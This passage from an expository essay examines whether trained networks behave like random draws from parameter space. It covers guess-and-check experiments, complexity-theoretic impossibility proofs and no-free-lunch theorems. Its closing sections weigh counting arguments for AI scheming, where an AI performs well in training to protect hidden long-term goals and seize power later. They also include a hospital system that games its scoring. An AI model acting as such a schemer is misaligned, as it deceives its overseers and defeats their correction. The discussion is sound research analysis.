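| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study | 83.6% |
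| SGD from properly scaled weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights affects SGD but not guess and check. In a ReLU network, multiplying all of a layer's weights by 5 multiplies the scores for both classes by 5, so the predicted class doesn't change. SGD's loss does change, because it falls as the correct class's lead grows. LeNet has five layers, so weights between −1 and 1 give scores about 5^5, or 3,125, times as large as weights between −0.2 and 0.2. A lead of 0.01 becomes 31, and the slope of the loss with respect to that lead falls from about 0.5 to about 3 × 10^−14, so SGD practically stops once it has the right labels.

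Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 properly scaled networks that guess and check had found. These networks made no training errors, but SGD could still increase the leads. Their average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. So for this task, the settings that generalise best take up only a small part of the volume, and gradient descent moves towards them. The architecture also matters, since guessing reached 82.8% from 16 images on a task where chance is 50%.

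### More neurons and more layers

Width and depth had different effects in these experiments. As LeNet grew wider, SGD's test accuracy improved, while guess and check's test accuracy and its probability of fitting the training data stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein conclude that the improvement came from SGD. In wider networks, SGD placed the boundary between the classes farther from the images, so small changes to an image were less likely to change how the network classified it.

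Adding layers made guess and check generalise worse and lowered its fit probability. With SGD, generalisation got worse or stayed about the same, depending on the network and task. Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture, because it appeared with both methods. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well when they have enough data.

Chiang and colleagues reported that extra width helped guess and check. They compared networks of different widths at the same adjusted loss, but their adjustment depends on the sizes of the weight matrices, so it isn't comparable across widths. Peleg and Hein instead adjusted for how sharply the output responds to the input and found the opposite. Average test accuracy avoids the problem, and by that measure width made little difference to guess and check.

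The narrowest LeNet had only 269 parameters, but it generalised well when trained with SGD on 400 images. Parameter settings that generalise well therefore exist even in this network, but SGD fails to find them when it has only a few images.

### Width and depth in a simpler model

Alexander and colleagues proved separate results for width and depth in matrix factorisation, a simplified model that theorists often use in place of a neural network. The task is to recover a table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. The model represents the table as a product of weight matrices, and its width is the size of the inner matrices.

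The true table has low rank, meaning that its rows follow a few shared patterns. In a rank-one table every row is a multiple of the same row. If three entries of a two-by-two table are known,

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 3 | ? |

then rank one forces the last entry to be 6. A procedure generalises in this setting if it fills in what the measurements leave open.

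With random weights, each entry of the product is a sum over the inner neurons. As the width grows, the entries behave more and more like independent draws from a normal distribution, so knowing three of them doesn't help predict the fourth. Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check therefore becomes no better than drawing a single random setting and ignoring the data. For normally distributed weights, its advantage shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had already proved, for products of two matrices, that gradient descent from very small starting weights recovers the table. This comparison was the first proof that gradient descent can generalise better than guess and check.

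Depth has the opposite effect in this model. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so it is close to rank one. If the true table also has rank one, guesses that match the measurements are usually close to it everywhere. Alexander and colleagues prove that the chance of a poor result falls at least as fast as 1/depth. In experiments with five-by-five tables and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent did well with linear and tanh activations.

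Each theorem needs restrictive assumptions. The width theorem requires an activation function that is symmetric about zero, which excludes ReLU, and it keeps the required closeness of fit fixed as the width grows. The depth theorem requires a rank-one target, which is exactly the kind that depth favours. In the theorems, test performance also depends only on directions at right angles to every measurement, whereas new images usually resemble the training images, so even an infinitely wide random network can carry information from the training images to new ones. This would explain why random sampling did so well in Mingard and colleagues' experiment even though it assumed infinite width.

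### Why narrow teachers don't contradict this

Buzaglo and colleagues prove that guessing parameters at random generalises well even when the student network is wide, provided that a narrow teacher network labels the data. This is consistent with the width theorem once the amount of data is taken into account.

In the earlier example, a student with 100 hidden neurons had at least one chance in 2^480 of matching its two-neuron teacher. That chance is a lower limit on the fit probability, so it can go into the bound on the error. With 10,000 training examples and δ = 5%, the results are:

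| Student's hidden neurons | Bits that must match | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 480 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 4,080 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 40,080 | 94% |

Adding examples at a fixed width makes the guarantee as strong as one likes, but adding enough width with the number of examples fixed makes it useless, since even guessing between two classes does better than 94% error. Alexander and colleagues keep the measurements fixed and let the width grow without limit, so the narrow-teacher guarantee becomes useless in their setting.

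The sampling distributions differ as well. The narrow-teacher proof needs the extra neurons to be switched off. With continuous weights this has probability zero, so every extra neuron adds a little to the output. So neither "guessing generalises worse in wider networks" nor its opposite is a general law.

### Counting the solutions by random walk

Guess and check doesn't work for larger training sets because parameter settings that fit the data become too rare. In 2001, Wang and Landau published a method for a similar problem in physics, counting the arrangements of a material that have an unusual energy. Pakman and colleagues used this method to estimate how many settings of a network fit the training data and reach each level of test accuracy.

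Their networks have weights of −1 or +1, and the walk through the settings works as follows:

1. Start from some setting, and give every combination of training and test accuracy a tally of zero.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and measure the new accuracies.
3. If the new combination has a lower or equal tally, accept the change. If its tally is higher by d, accept with probability e^−d.
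4. Add a fixed amount, at first 1, to the tally of the current combination, whether or not the setting changed.
5. When the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, halve the amount and continue, until it is tiny.

Each tally ends up as the logarithm of the number of settings in its combination, plus a constant shared by all the tallies. With ten coins, for example, there are 252 ways to get five heads and only one way to get ten, so a walk that flips coins at random keeps returning to five heads. Each visit raises the tally for five heads and makes the next visit less likely. The visits even out only when the tally for five heads exceeds the tally for ten by ln 252, the logarithm of the ratio of the counts.

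To save time, Pakman and colleagues considered only parameter settings that made at most five training errors and had test accuracies within a limited range around the most common value. The longest run still took 645 hours. The number of fitting settings fell so steeply on both sides of the most common accuracy that a random fitting network would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to it.

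### The gap with more training data

Pakman and colleagues wanted to explain why earlier results conflicted. Peleg and Hein had found that guessed networks generalised clearly worse than gradient-trained ones, in experiments that mostly used 32 training images or fewer. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used larger training sets and estimated the densities with techniques from molecular simulation. In many of their tasks, the typical low-loss network generalised as well as or better than networks trained with carefully tuned SGD, though in one example this advantage disappeared in wide networks.

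Pakman and colleagues therefore varied the number of training images between 30 and 600. They used three network designs and two ten-class image sets, MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing. For comparison, they trained the same networks with versions of gradient descent adapted to two-valued weights. The table shows test accuracy for the smallest design.

| Data | Training images | Random fitting network | Gradient descent on all the data | SGD |
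|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, gradient descent on all the data led by 30.2 points with 30 images and by 13.5 with 600. The lead was smaller with 600 images than with 30 in every design and on both image datasets, but it didn't always shrink with each increase in the number of images. For the deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3, then rose to 12.6.

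Measuring the gap in percentage points overstates the convergence, because there is less room for a gap when both methods are accurate. With 30 MNIST images, the random network in the table makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent on all the data, and with 600 images it makes 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the same ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The evidence that more data brings the methods together is therefore clearer for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST.

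Extra width slightly improved the random networks in five of the six comparisons with the smallest design. Peleg and Hein had found almost no effect, and in matrix factorisation the effect is harmful. These studies differ in the number of training images, the kind of weights and the task, so there is no reason to expect width to have the same effect in all of them.

### Networks trained to generalise badly

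Another test compares the volumes around individual trained networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by making its loss also reward wrong answers on a separate set of images, so the poisoned network fitted the ordinary training data but did worse on new data.

Scherlis and Belrose then used the method behind their Pythia estimate to measure the region around each network in which behaviour stays almost the same. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller region, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But it had the larger region for much of training, and the order reversed only after about 30,000 steps. At about the same time, the losses on ordinary validation images and on the poison images diverged sharply. They suggest that the poisoning at first just slowed learning,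 and later forced the network to learn something more complicated.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found the same effect of poisoning on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured the region in which the training loss stays low, instead of the region in which behaviour stays the same. Adding mislabelled images, amounting to only about 3% of the training set, made this region noticeably smaller.

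However, a small region isn't a reliable sign of poor generalisation. Fan and colleagues also compared a network trained on 60 MNIST images with one trained on all 60,000, measuring the loss on only the 60 images. Both networks fit those images, and the one trained on 60 had the larger region, but its test accuracy was about 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the other. With so little data, networks in the large regions generalise poorly, and random search is unlikely to find the best settings. Adding images shrinks the large regions faster than the small ones, until the region that generalises better is the larger one.

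The pattern was less regular on other tasks. When networks learned arithmetic modulo 97, the region kept shrinking through a long training run while test accuracy rose. With enough training data, a trained network sometimes had a smaller region than networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues point out that this could still fit the volume hypothesis if there are many such small regions.

The same caveat applies to the poisoning results. If each badly generalising region is a million times smaller than each good one but there are a billion times as many, the bad regions have a thousand times the total volume. Measuring one region at a time can't rule this out. The volume estimates are also uncertain, as they are for Pythia.

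### From small networks to large ones

In small image classifiers, the architecture accounts for a good part of generalisation, since random networks that fit a few images do far better than chance on new ones. Gradient descent with suitable starting weights usually improves on this. It was more accurate than random networks in every MNIST comparison by Peleg and Hein or by Pakman and colleagues that used properly scaled or adapted training. The size of the improvement depends on the data and on the network's width and depth.

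We can't tell from these studies how large the difference is in a large language model. The biggest network in Pakman and colleagues' counts had 151,862 two-valued weights and at most 600 training images. The gap mostly narrowed over that range, but we can't tell from the trend how large it would be with billions of continuous weights and trillions of tokens. Extrapolating from width is no safer, because extra width helped random networks in some studies and hurt them or made no difference in others.

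The comparison also changes for language models. The image classifiers reached zero training error, so one could compare the perfect fits each method found. A language model's loss doesn't reach zero, because text often has several reasonable continuations. One would have to choose a loss threshold and count every parameter setting below it, and a looser threshold would include worse models.

Similar test accuracy is also only limited evidence that two networks generalise alike. Mingard and colleagues treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images drawn from the same source as the training images. Such networks could still behave differently on unusual inputs, and comparing average accuracy reveals even less about how they would behave there.

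A direct test would measure what share of possible starting weights leads to a given behaviour after training, and compare it with the share of random settings that already have that behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the first share from how small changes to the starting weights alter the final ones. The comparison would show how far training departs from a random draw, without anyone having to guess a working model.

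## Arguments that learning cannot search so large a space

Random search is hopeless for large models because so few parameter settings work. Some critics argue that training faces a similar problem, because there are too many possible programs or behaviours for any learning method to find a capable one in a realistic time. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed version of this argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They present a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the time or data required grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could supply enough. They conclude that human-level AI is not inevitable in the foreseeable future, and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously.

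### An engineer with perfect data

The argument imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real one:

- Human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a human exists.
- Ingenia can draw examples of human behaviour at will. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it, and none contains errors.
- Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
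- The program may be up to K bits long, and Ingenia can buy more memory to raise K.

A string of n bits describes each situation s. Out of a set B of possible behaviours, a smaller set B_s contains those that a human might show in that situation. Ingenia has to find a program A for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be appropriate, so A only has to beat chance by ε(n). Ingenia needs to succeed only with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If the power is 2 and n is 1,000, each can be as small as one in a million.

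In the critical essay *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges gives the paper's illustration of how fast the problem grows: a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. One yes-or-no choice per second for 900 seconds would produce about that many, since 2^900 is roughly 8 × 10^270.

### The hardness proof

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The task is to determine, from samples of n-bit inputs with yes-or-no labels, whether an efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label or no program of at most k bits does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

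These cases look easy to tell apart, but the problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and an efficient method for any NP-hard problem would lead to efficient methods for all of them. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose an efficient learning method M solves Ingenia's problem.
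2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its inputs as situations and its labels as behaviours, and let M learn from the samples with K = k.
3. Test the resulting program on new samples. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, none exists, because M would probably have found something better than chance.
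5. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible if the usual belief about NP is right. So M doesn't exist.

### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the error is in step 2. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original paper, published this reply in 2026 under a slightly different title. Step 1 assumes only that M can learn human behaviour, while step 2 gives M data from an artificial problem that may look nothing like human behaviour. M could fail on those data and still learn from people. The original paper uses the same symbol for both kinds of data, which makes the change hard to notice.

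Guerzhoy reports that the paper's appendix requires the learning method M to learn "regardless of the distribution" the examples come from. With that requirement the proof works, but it shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern a computer can efficiently generate. Theorists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are not learnable. A method can learn human behaviour without being able to learn everything.

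The proof would be unchanged if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs". It would then show that no one can train a network to classify ImageNet, which researchers have been doing since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The brightness task also shows why the number of possible situations is a poor measure of difficulty. There are about 10^24,082 possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, far more than 10^270, but a learner only has to find one threshold. Gyges points out that a phone's autocorrect likewise beats chance without checking every possible text. Gyges calls the whole paper a counting argument, which is accurate for the illustration but not for the proof, because the proof depends on Hirahara's theorem and would be just as valid, or invalid,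 without the 10^270.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that their result is a lower limit on the real difficulty, because Ingenia has perfect data and real engineers don't. But Ingenia also has to learn arbitrary patterns, which makes the problem harder than the real one, perhaps enormously so. The proof doesn't show which difference matters more, so it doesn't establish that limit.

### Attempts to repair the proof

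A better proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, from which one could try to show that some of that behaviour is unlearnable. For example, people can follow algorithms with pen and paper, including cryptographic ones whose results are practically impossible to predict from examples.

Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough. If the data include the person's intermediate steps, learning may become much easier, as it did for networks given hints about parity. The training data may also contain code for the algorithm. Leaving out necessary information makes any task impossible, but only in a trivial sense. For example, no one can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret one-time pad, a random key used only once.

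Another problem with this repair is that the paper's success criterion averages over all situations, so a hard part doesn't make the whole task hard. If one situation in 100 required breaking a cipher, a learner could fail there every time and still do far better than chance on the other 99.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn images well partly because they detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image. Nobody knows whether a similarly helpful bias exists for all of human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that one does, and leaves open how difficult human behaviour is to learn.

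Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also objects that evolution, a physical process, produced organisms with human-level language. If no physical process can do that efficiently, then either the usual belief about NP is wrong or an exponentially unlikely event occurred. This objection counts against van Rooij and colleagues' broader claim that the creation of minds cannot be automated. It is weaker evidence about training, because evolution had billions of years and didn't learn from recorded examples of human behaviour.

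van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, restate the theorem without answering the objection about arbitrary data. They write that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. A footnote accepts that AI systems may predict or imitate human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", and limits the impossibility to performance across all domains. In a later version of the article, AI systems "cannot realistically" approximate human cognition, where the preprint had "cannot possibly".

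The theorem doesn't support this distinction between narrow and general tasks. Its hard cases have only two possible behaviours, yes and no, and the proof doesn't refer to generality. Input size doesn't separate narrow tasks from general ones either. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, takes about 1.2 million bits, while 900 bits are enough to distinguish the 10^270 situations in the conversation.

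### How current systems compare with the criterion

The low standard in van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is very easy to meet for human behaviour, although they say that existing AI systems fail even this. If "Sorry, could you say that again?" is an acceptable reply in 1% of situations, a program that always gives that reply beats chance by about a percentage point, because a random string of bits is almost never acceptable. So a task that is intractable for arbitrary data can be trivial for human data, as Guerzhoy's objection implies.

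Language models do far better than random guessing. Suppose the situation is a piece of text and the behaviour is the next byte its author wrote. A random guess is right once in 256 times. Large language models have an average log loss of less than one bit per byte, so a byte drawn from their predictions matches the author's more than half the time.

Predicting text well doesn't establish that a model thinks like a person. Van Rooij and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems make mistakes that people don't, which is the right kind of evidence on that question. But they also write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. If every such finding is attributed to weak testing, no success could count against their conclusion.

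Whether training can find a capable system is easier to test. GPT 5.6 Sol Pro found the proof in Kerger's 2026 paper on search without gradients, and the proof settled a question that had been open for decades. The size of the search space did not prevent training from producing a model that could do this, though the model may reason quite differently from a human mathematician.

### No free lunch

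People also argue that learning can't work in general by citing an older result, the no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem covers methods that search for a good setting by checking the value of one setting at a time. If every possible assignment of values to settings is equally likely, all such methods that never check the same setting twice perform equally well on average.

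This average includes loss functions in which neighbouring settings have unrelated losses. In the seedling model, 37 of the 10,000 settings on the grid with one decimal place have a loss below 0.1. If the 10,000 loss values are shuffled randomly among the settings, any method needs about 263 looks on average to find a loss below 0.1, even if it compares neighbouring settings and moves in the direction that seems to go downhill. The neighbours of a good setting are no better than any others, so there is no slope to follow. On the real loss, gradient descent needed four steps because nearby lines make similar errors.

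Wolpert had proved a similar theorem for learning from examples. Suppose there are 100 possible inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a learner sees the labels of 90. If every function is equally likely, so is each of the 1,024 ways of labelling the other ten, and every learner gets five of them right on average. There are 2^100 functions in total, and most have no pattern. Fewer than one in 500 trillion can be computed by a program of 50 bits or less.

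The theorems are correct, but they don't predict how a typical training run will go, because real tasks aren't drawn evenly from all possible functions. As Gyges notes, the problems people want to solve tend to resemble one another, so a technique that works on one often works on others. Neural networks also favour simple functions, even with random parameters.

The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists the no-free-lunch theorems and also "free lunch" results for continuous spaces, where the equality between methods can fail. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learning method that is better than all others on every task. A method that does better than guessing on some functions must do worse than guessing on others.

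### Training three neurons

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1988), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with n inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron outputs one value if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and another value otherwise. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given training set is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

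The proof turns a known hard puzzle into training data. In the puzzle, someone has to divide people into two teams so that no group on a given list ends up entirely on one team. The network gets one input bit per person, and the training set contains these examples:

- With every bit at 0, the answer is "yes".
- With only one person's bit at 1, the answer is "no". There is one such example for each person.
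- With the bits of a listed group at 1 and the rest at 0, the answer is "yes".

Suppose the output neuron outputs "yes" only when both hidden neurons do. Then at least one hidden neuron must output "no" for each single-person example, and that neuron gives the person's team. If a whole listed group were on the same team, each member's weight would be negative enough to turn that neuron's "yes" into a "no". Their combined weights would lower the sum even further, so the neuron would also output "no" for the group, contradicting the group's label. Weights that fit the data therefore give a valid division into teams, and vice versa. The full proof adds more examples that force the output neuron to behave this way.

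A fast training method that worked for every data set would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind. But ordinary training data don't encode such puzzles. Guerzhoy makes the same point about SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. SAT is NP-complete, but it is easy when every condition involves only two values, so a particular case of SAT isn't necessarily hard.

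The difficulty also disappears if the network is large enough for its data. Blum and Rivest extended their proof to some networks with more hidden neurons, but with enough of them, the same data can be fitted without any search. Each "yes" example gets its own hidden neuron, with a weight of +1 where the example's string of bits has a 1, a weight of −1 where it has a 0, and a threshold just below the number of ones, so that the neuron responds only to that string. The output neuron outputs "yes" when any hidden neuron responds. This network fits the examples perfectly, but it has only memorised them and would be useless on new ones.

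Practical training is closer to this second case. Networks usually have many more neurons than the smallest network that could fit the data, and the convergence theorems for wide networks show that gradient descent can then fit any labels. Language models don't need a perfect fit, only a low loss. Blum and Rivest's neurons also switch abruptly from "no" to "yes", so ordinary gradient descent couldn't train them because it has no slope to follow.

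### Limits that more computing power won't remove

If NP-complete problems can't be solved efficiently, as is widely believed, then no efficient method can learn everything that a computer can efficiently generate, whatever its algorithm or network size. Cryptography depends on this kind of difficulty. Gradient descent also fails on some simple functions, such as parities of many bits, which a program can compute in one line.

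Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that a program can exist without anyone having a feasible way to find it. Even if human minds are computations, their existence doesn't make human-level AI inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable.

Since neither worst-case theorems nor the size of the search space can determine whether training will work for most tasks, researchers can train on smaller versions and measure how fast the required computation grows. In Barak and colleagues' parity experiments, for example, it grew so steeply with the number of hidden bits that finding fifteen among thirty would be far from feasible.

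## Arguments that treat a trained model as a random draw

People who think that learning can't search so large a space expect training to fail. Those who make counting arguments assume instead that training will produce a capable AI, and they try to predict what it will be like from how many possible models there are of each kind. For example, they argue that if most of the models that would do well in training are deceptive, training will probably produce a deceptive one.

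A lottery shows what such an argument needs. When 999 of 1,000 tickets lose, any given ticket almost certainly loses, but only because every ticket has the same chance. For two kinds of model, A and B, the general rule is

chance of A / chance of B = (number of A / number of B) × (average chance of one A / average chance of one B)

Counting gives the first ratio on the right. The second depends on how training works, and it can outweigh any count.

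### Carlsmith's argument about scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a detailed version of the argument along with many doubts about it. A schemer is an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. It has to meet three conditions:

- It understands that it is in training and what the training rewards. Carlsmith calls this situational awareness.
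- It has goals that extend beyond the current episode, the period over which training pushes it to do well.
- It expects good performance in training to help it gain power for those goals.

Having a goal means here that the AI makes and carries out plans towards some objective. Suppose trainers reward an AI for collecting gold coins within an episode. An AI that values gold coins in the episode would earn high reward. So would one that values all round gold objects, if coins are the only such objects in training, and so would one that values the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all of future time. Whichever it values, its best plan might be to collect coins now, so that training leaves its goal alone, and to pursue the goal later. The argument then runs:

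1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
2. Schemers can earn it with a very wide range of long-term goals.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers earn high reward.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because the last step works only if every individual model is about equally likely. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but someone who prefers Mexican food will probably still choose a Mexican restaurant. Training might similarly favour one class of models.

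Carlsmith does find the "hazy" version persuasive. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them all, the possibility deserves real weight. The number of ways still matters in this version. An AI could also perform well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith gives this little weight because it is just one odd goal. Carlsmith admits that the hazy argument is unprincipled, and suspects that it may seem convincing partly because so many colleagues take scheming seriously.

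An example in the same work shows how easily training could overturn a conclusion based on counting goals. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal that earns high reward. If each step of gradient descent at least halves the remaining possibilities, then 100 steps that select against schemers would cancel their numerical advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. The steps must actually select against schemers, though, because a step that lowers the loss equally for both kinds of model leaves the odds unchanged.

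Carlsmith thinks there may be some pressure of this kind against schemers, because a schemer needs extra computation to work out that it should perform well and to check whether to stop. In a rough calculation, this takes 10 of a model's 10,000 successive steps of computation, or 0.1%. A schemer can have a simpler goal, but that saves at most about a millionth of the parameters. A comparison of the finished models therefore slightly favours non-schemers, though both effects may be too small to matter.

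Scheming may also be a poor strategy, since training could keep changing a model's goal even while the model performs well. Carlsmith puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% and acknowledges that this is a gut feeling. The estimate applies to an AI somewhat more capable than people that already pursues goals coherently and understands its situation, after ordinary training on long real-world tasks.

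### Three claims about training

The inference that training is more likely to produce one kind of model because there are more possible models of that kind could rest on different claims about training. People on both sides often treat these claims as the same.

| Claim | What it means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Even draw | Training is equally likely to end at any function, or any goal, that fits the training data | Networks that regularly do well on new data |
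| Weighted draw | Training is more likely to end at a function that more parameter settings compute | Evidence that the starting point or the route changes the outcome |
| Open behaviour | Models that behave alike in training can behave differently elsewhere | Nothing about the training method, since only more varied data would narrow the possibilities |

According to the strong version of the volume hypothesis, a trained model is a weighted random draw. Every way of fitting a model, including guess and check, leaves some of its behaviour undetermined. That fact alone gives no probabilities, so a forecast also needs a claim about which of the possible behaviours training favours.

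### The same argument applied to addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any network that fits the data. They argue that the same assumption would wrongly predict that trained networks memorise their training data and fail to generalise. A network that generalises has to compute fairly specific outputs for new inputs, while one that merely memorises can output anything, so more of the networks that fit the data are ones that memorise it.

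Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 problems. With 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, there are about 10^430,100,828 possible functions from pairs to sums. About 10^430,096,561 of these get all 992 training problems right. Approximately one in 10^185,000,000 of those also gets more than half of the other problems right, yet the trained network generalised.

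The count treats every function as equally likely, as the no-free-lunch theorems do, but training clearly doesn't work that way. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. A normally trained network got 98.5% of test cases right. The researchers then added a reward for wrong answers and found nearby parameter settings that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on the test cases, where chance is 50%.

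The parallel with memorisation defeats the strict counting argument if "more" means more functions. Belrose and Pope also apply it to the hazy version, since there seem to be lots of ways for a network to memorise. This is less convincing, because the hazy argument gives a possibility some weight until evidence comes in, and we have an enormous amount of evidence about memorisation but much less about the goals of AIs that understand their own training. Still, many researchers once found the hazy argument about memorisation persuasive, and they were wrong.

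They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1%. Refuting an argument for scheming isn't enough to justify such a low figure, so it has to rest on their other reasons. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving. The 0.1% isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 25%, because Carlsmith's figure assumes an AI with coherent goals.

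### Three answers about one chord

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possible outcomes are equally likely unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The rule works for dice because manufacturers make them so that each face is equally likely to come up. Even then, the answer depends on how one lists the outcomes. If the list is the six faces, the rule gives a six a chance of 1/6, but if the list is "six" and "not six", it gives 1/2.

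Bertrand's paradox, which they mention in a footnote, is the standard reason to doubt that a sensible list always exists. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle of radius 1, and a chord, a straight line between two points of the circle, is drawn at random. The problem is to find the chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

Each side has length √3 and lies at a distance of ½ from the centre. A chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(1 − d²), so it is longer than a side whenever d is less than ½. The answer depends on what one draws evenly:

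| What one draws evenly | When the chord is longer than a side | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two points on the circle, which become the ends of the chord | The second point lies on the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| The distance d, from 0 to 1 | d is less than ½ | 1/2 |
| A point inside the circle, which becomes the middle of the chord | The point lies in the inner circle of radius ½, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

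All three methods treat every possibility as equally likely, but they give different answers because an even spread in one quantity is uneven in another. Most of a circle's area is near its edge, so points spread evenly over the area tend to give larger values of d, and therefore shorter chords.

The probability depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if a spinner picks two points on the rim, and 1/4 if darts land evenly on the disc and each marks the middle of a chord. For an AI, the procedure that matters is training. The method of selection also mattered for the single neuron with two inputs, where random parameters made "always yes" far more likely than an even draw from the 16 possible functions would.

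Defenders of counting arguments can answer that the choice of list hardly matters for AI, because harmless goals would be rare on almost any list not designed to favour them. But this answer uses indifference again, by treating the lists as equally good guesses about training. The same reasoning would also wrongly predict that clever animals rarely have legs, since presumably very few of the possible genomes for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs. Plenty of clever animals have legs because the process that produced them favoured legs. Counts can still be useful despite the paradox, but only to the extent that they match the process that makes the models.

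Some philosophers try to save the principle by restricting it. Belrose and Pope discuss Michael Huemer's proposal to apply it only to whatever is most basic in the explanation. Goals might be basic enough to count if an AI had a "goal slot" and a separate planner that pursued whatever the slot contained. Belrose and Pope think this design is unlikely, because training usually works better when it shapes the whole network for its tasks than when it maintains a general-purpose planner ready for any goal. They see "goal" as only a convenient description of certain patterns of behaviour. Carlsmith also expects goals to be mixed up with habits and rules of thumb.

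Even a model with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in any general way. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates N treatment plans at random, scores each one for the risk of a lawsuit, and uses the plan with the lowest score. With a very large N, the system would find plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it wouldn't start plotting against lawyers. This example shows that powerful search for a low score needn't lead to scheming, though the result would still be bad for patients. It doesn't show that no AI could scheme, since people pursue long-term goals and deceive one another without having a separate part of the mind that holds a goal.

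### Counting programs instead of functions

In the comments on the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs or parameter settings instead of functions. Many of these can compute the same function, and simple functions have the most, so by this count networks should generalise.

The addition example shows why. Suppose a program has 20,000 bits of memory, and any bits it doesn't need can have any value. A program that adds might need 1,000 bits, which leaves 19,000 free, so 2^19,000 settings of the memory contain it. A program that memorises the 992 sums needs about 14,170 bits for the answers alone, which leaves at most 5,830 free, so at most about 2^5,830 settings contain such a program, whatever it does on new problems. The settings that add outnumber those that memorise by more than 10^3,900 to 1.

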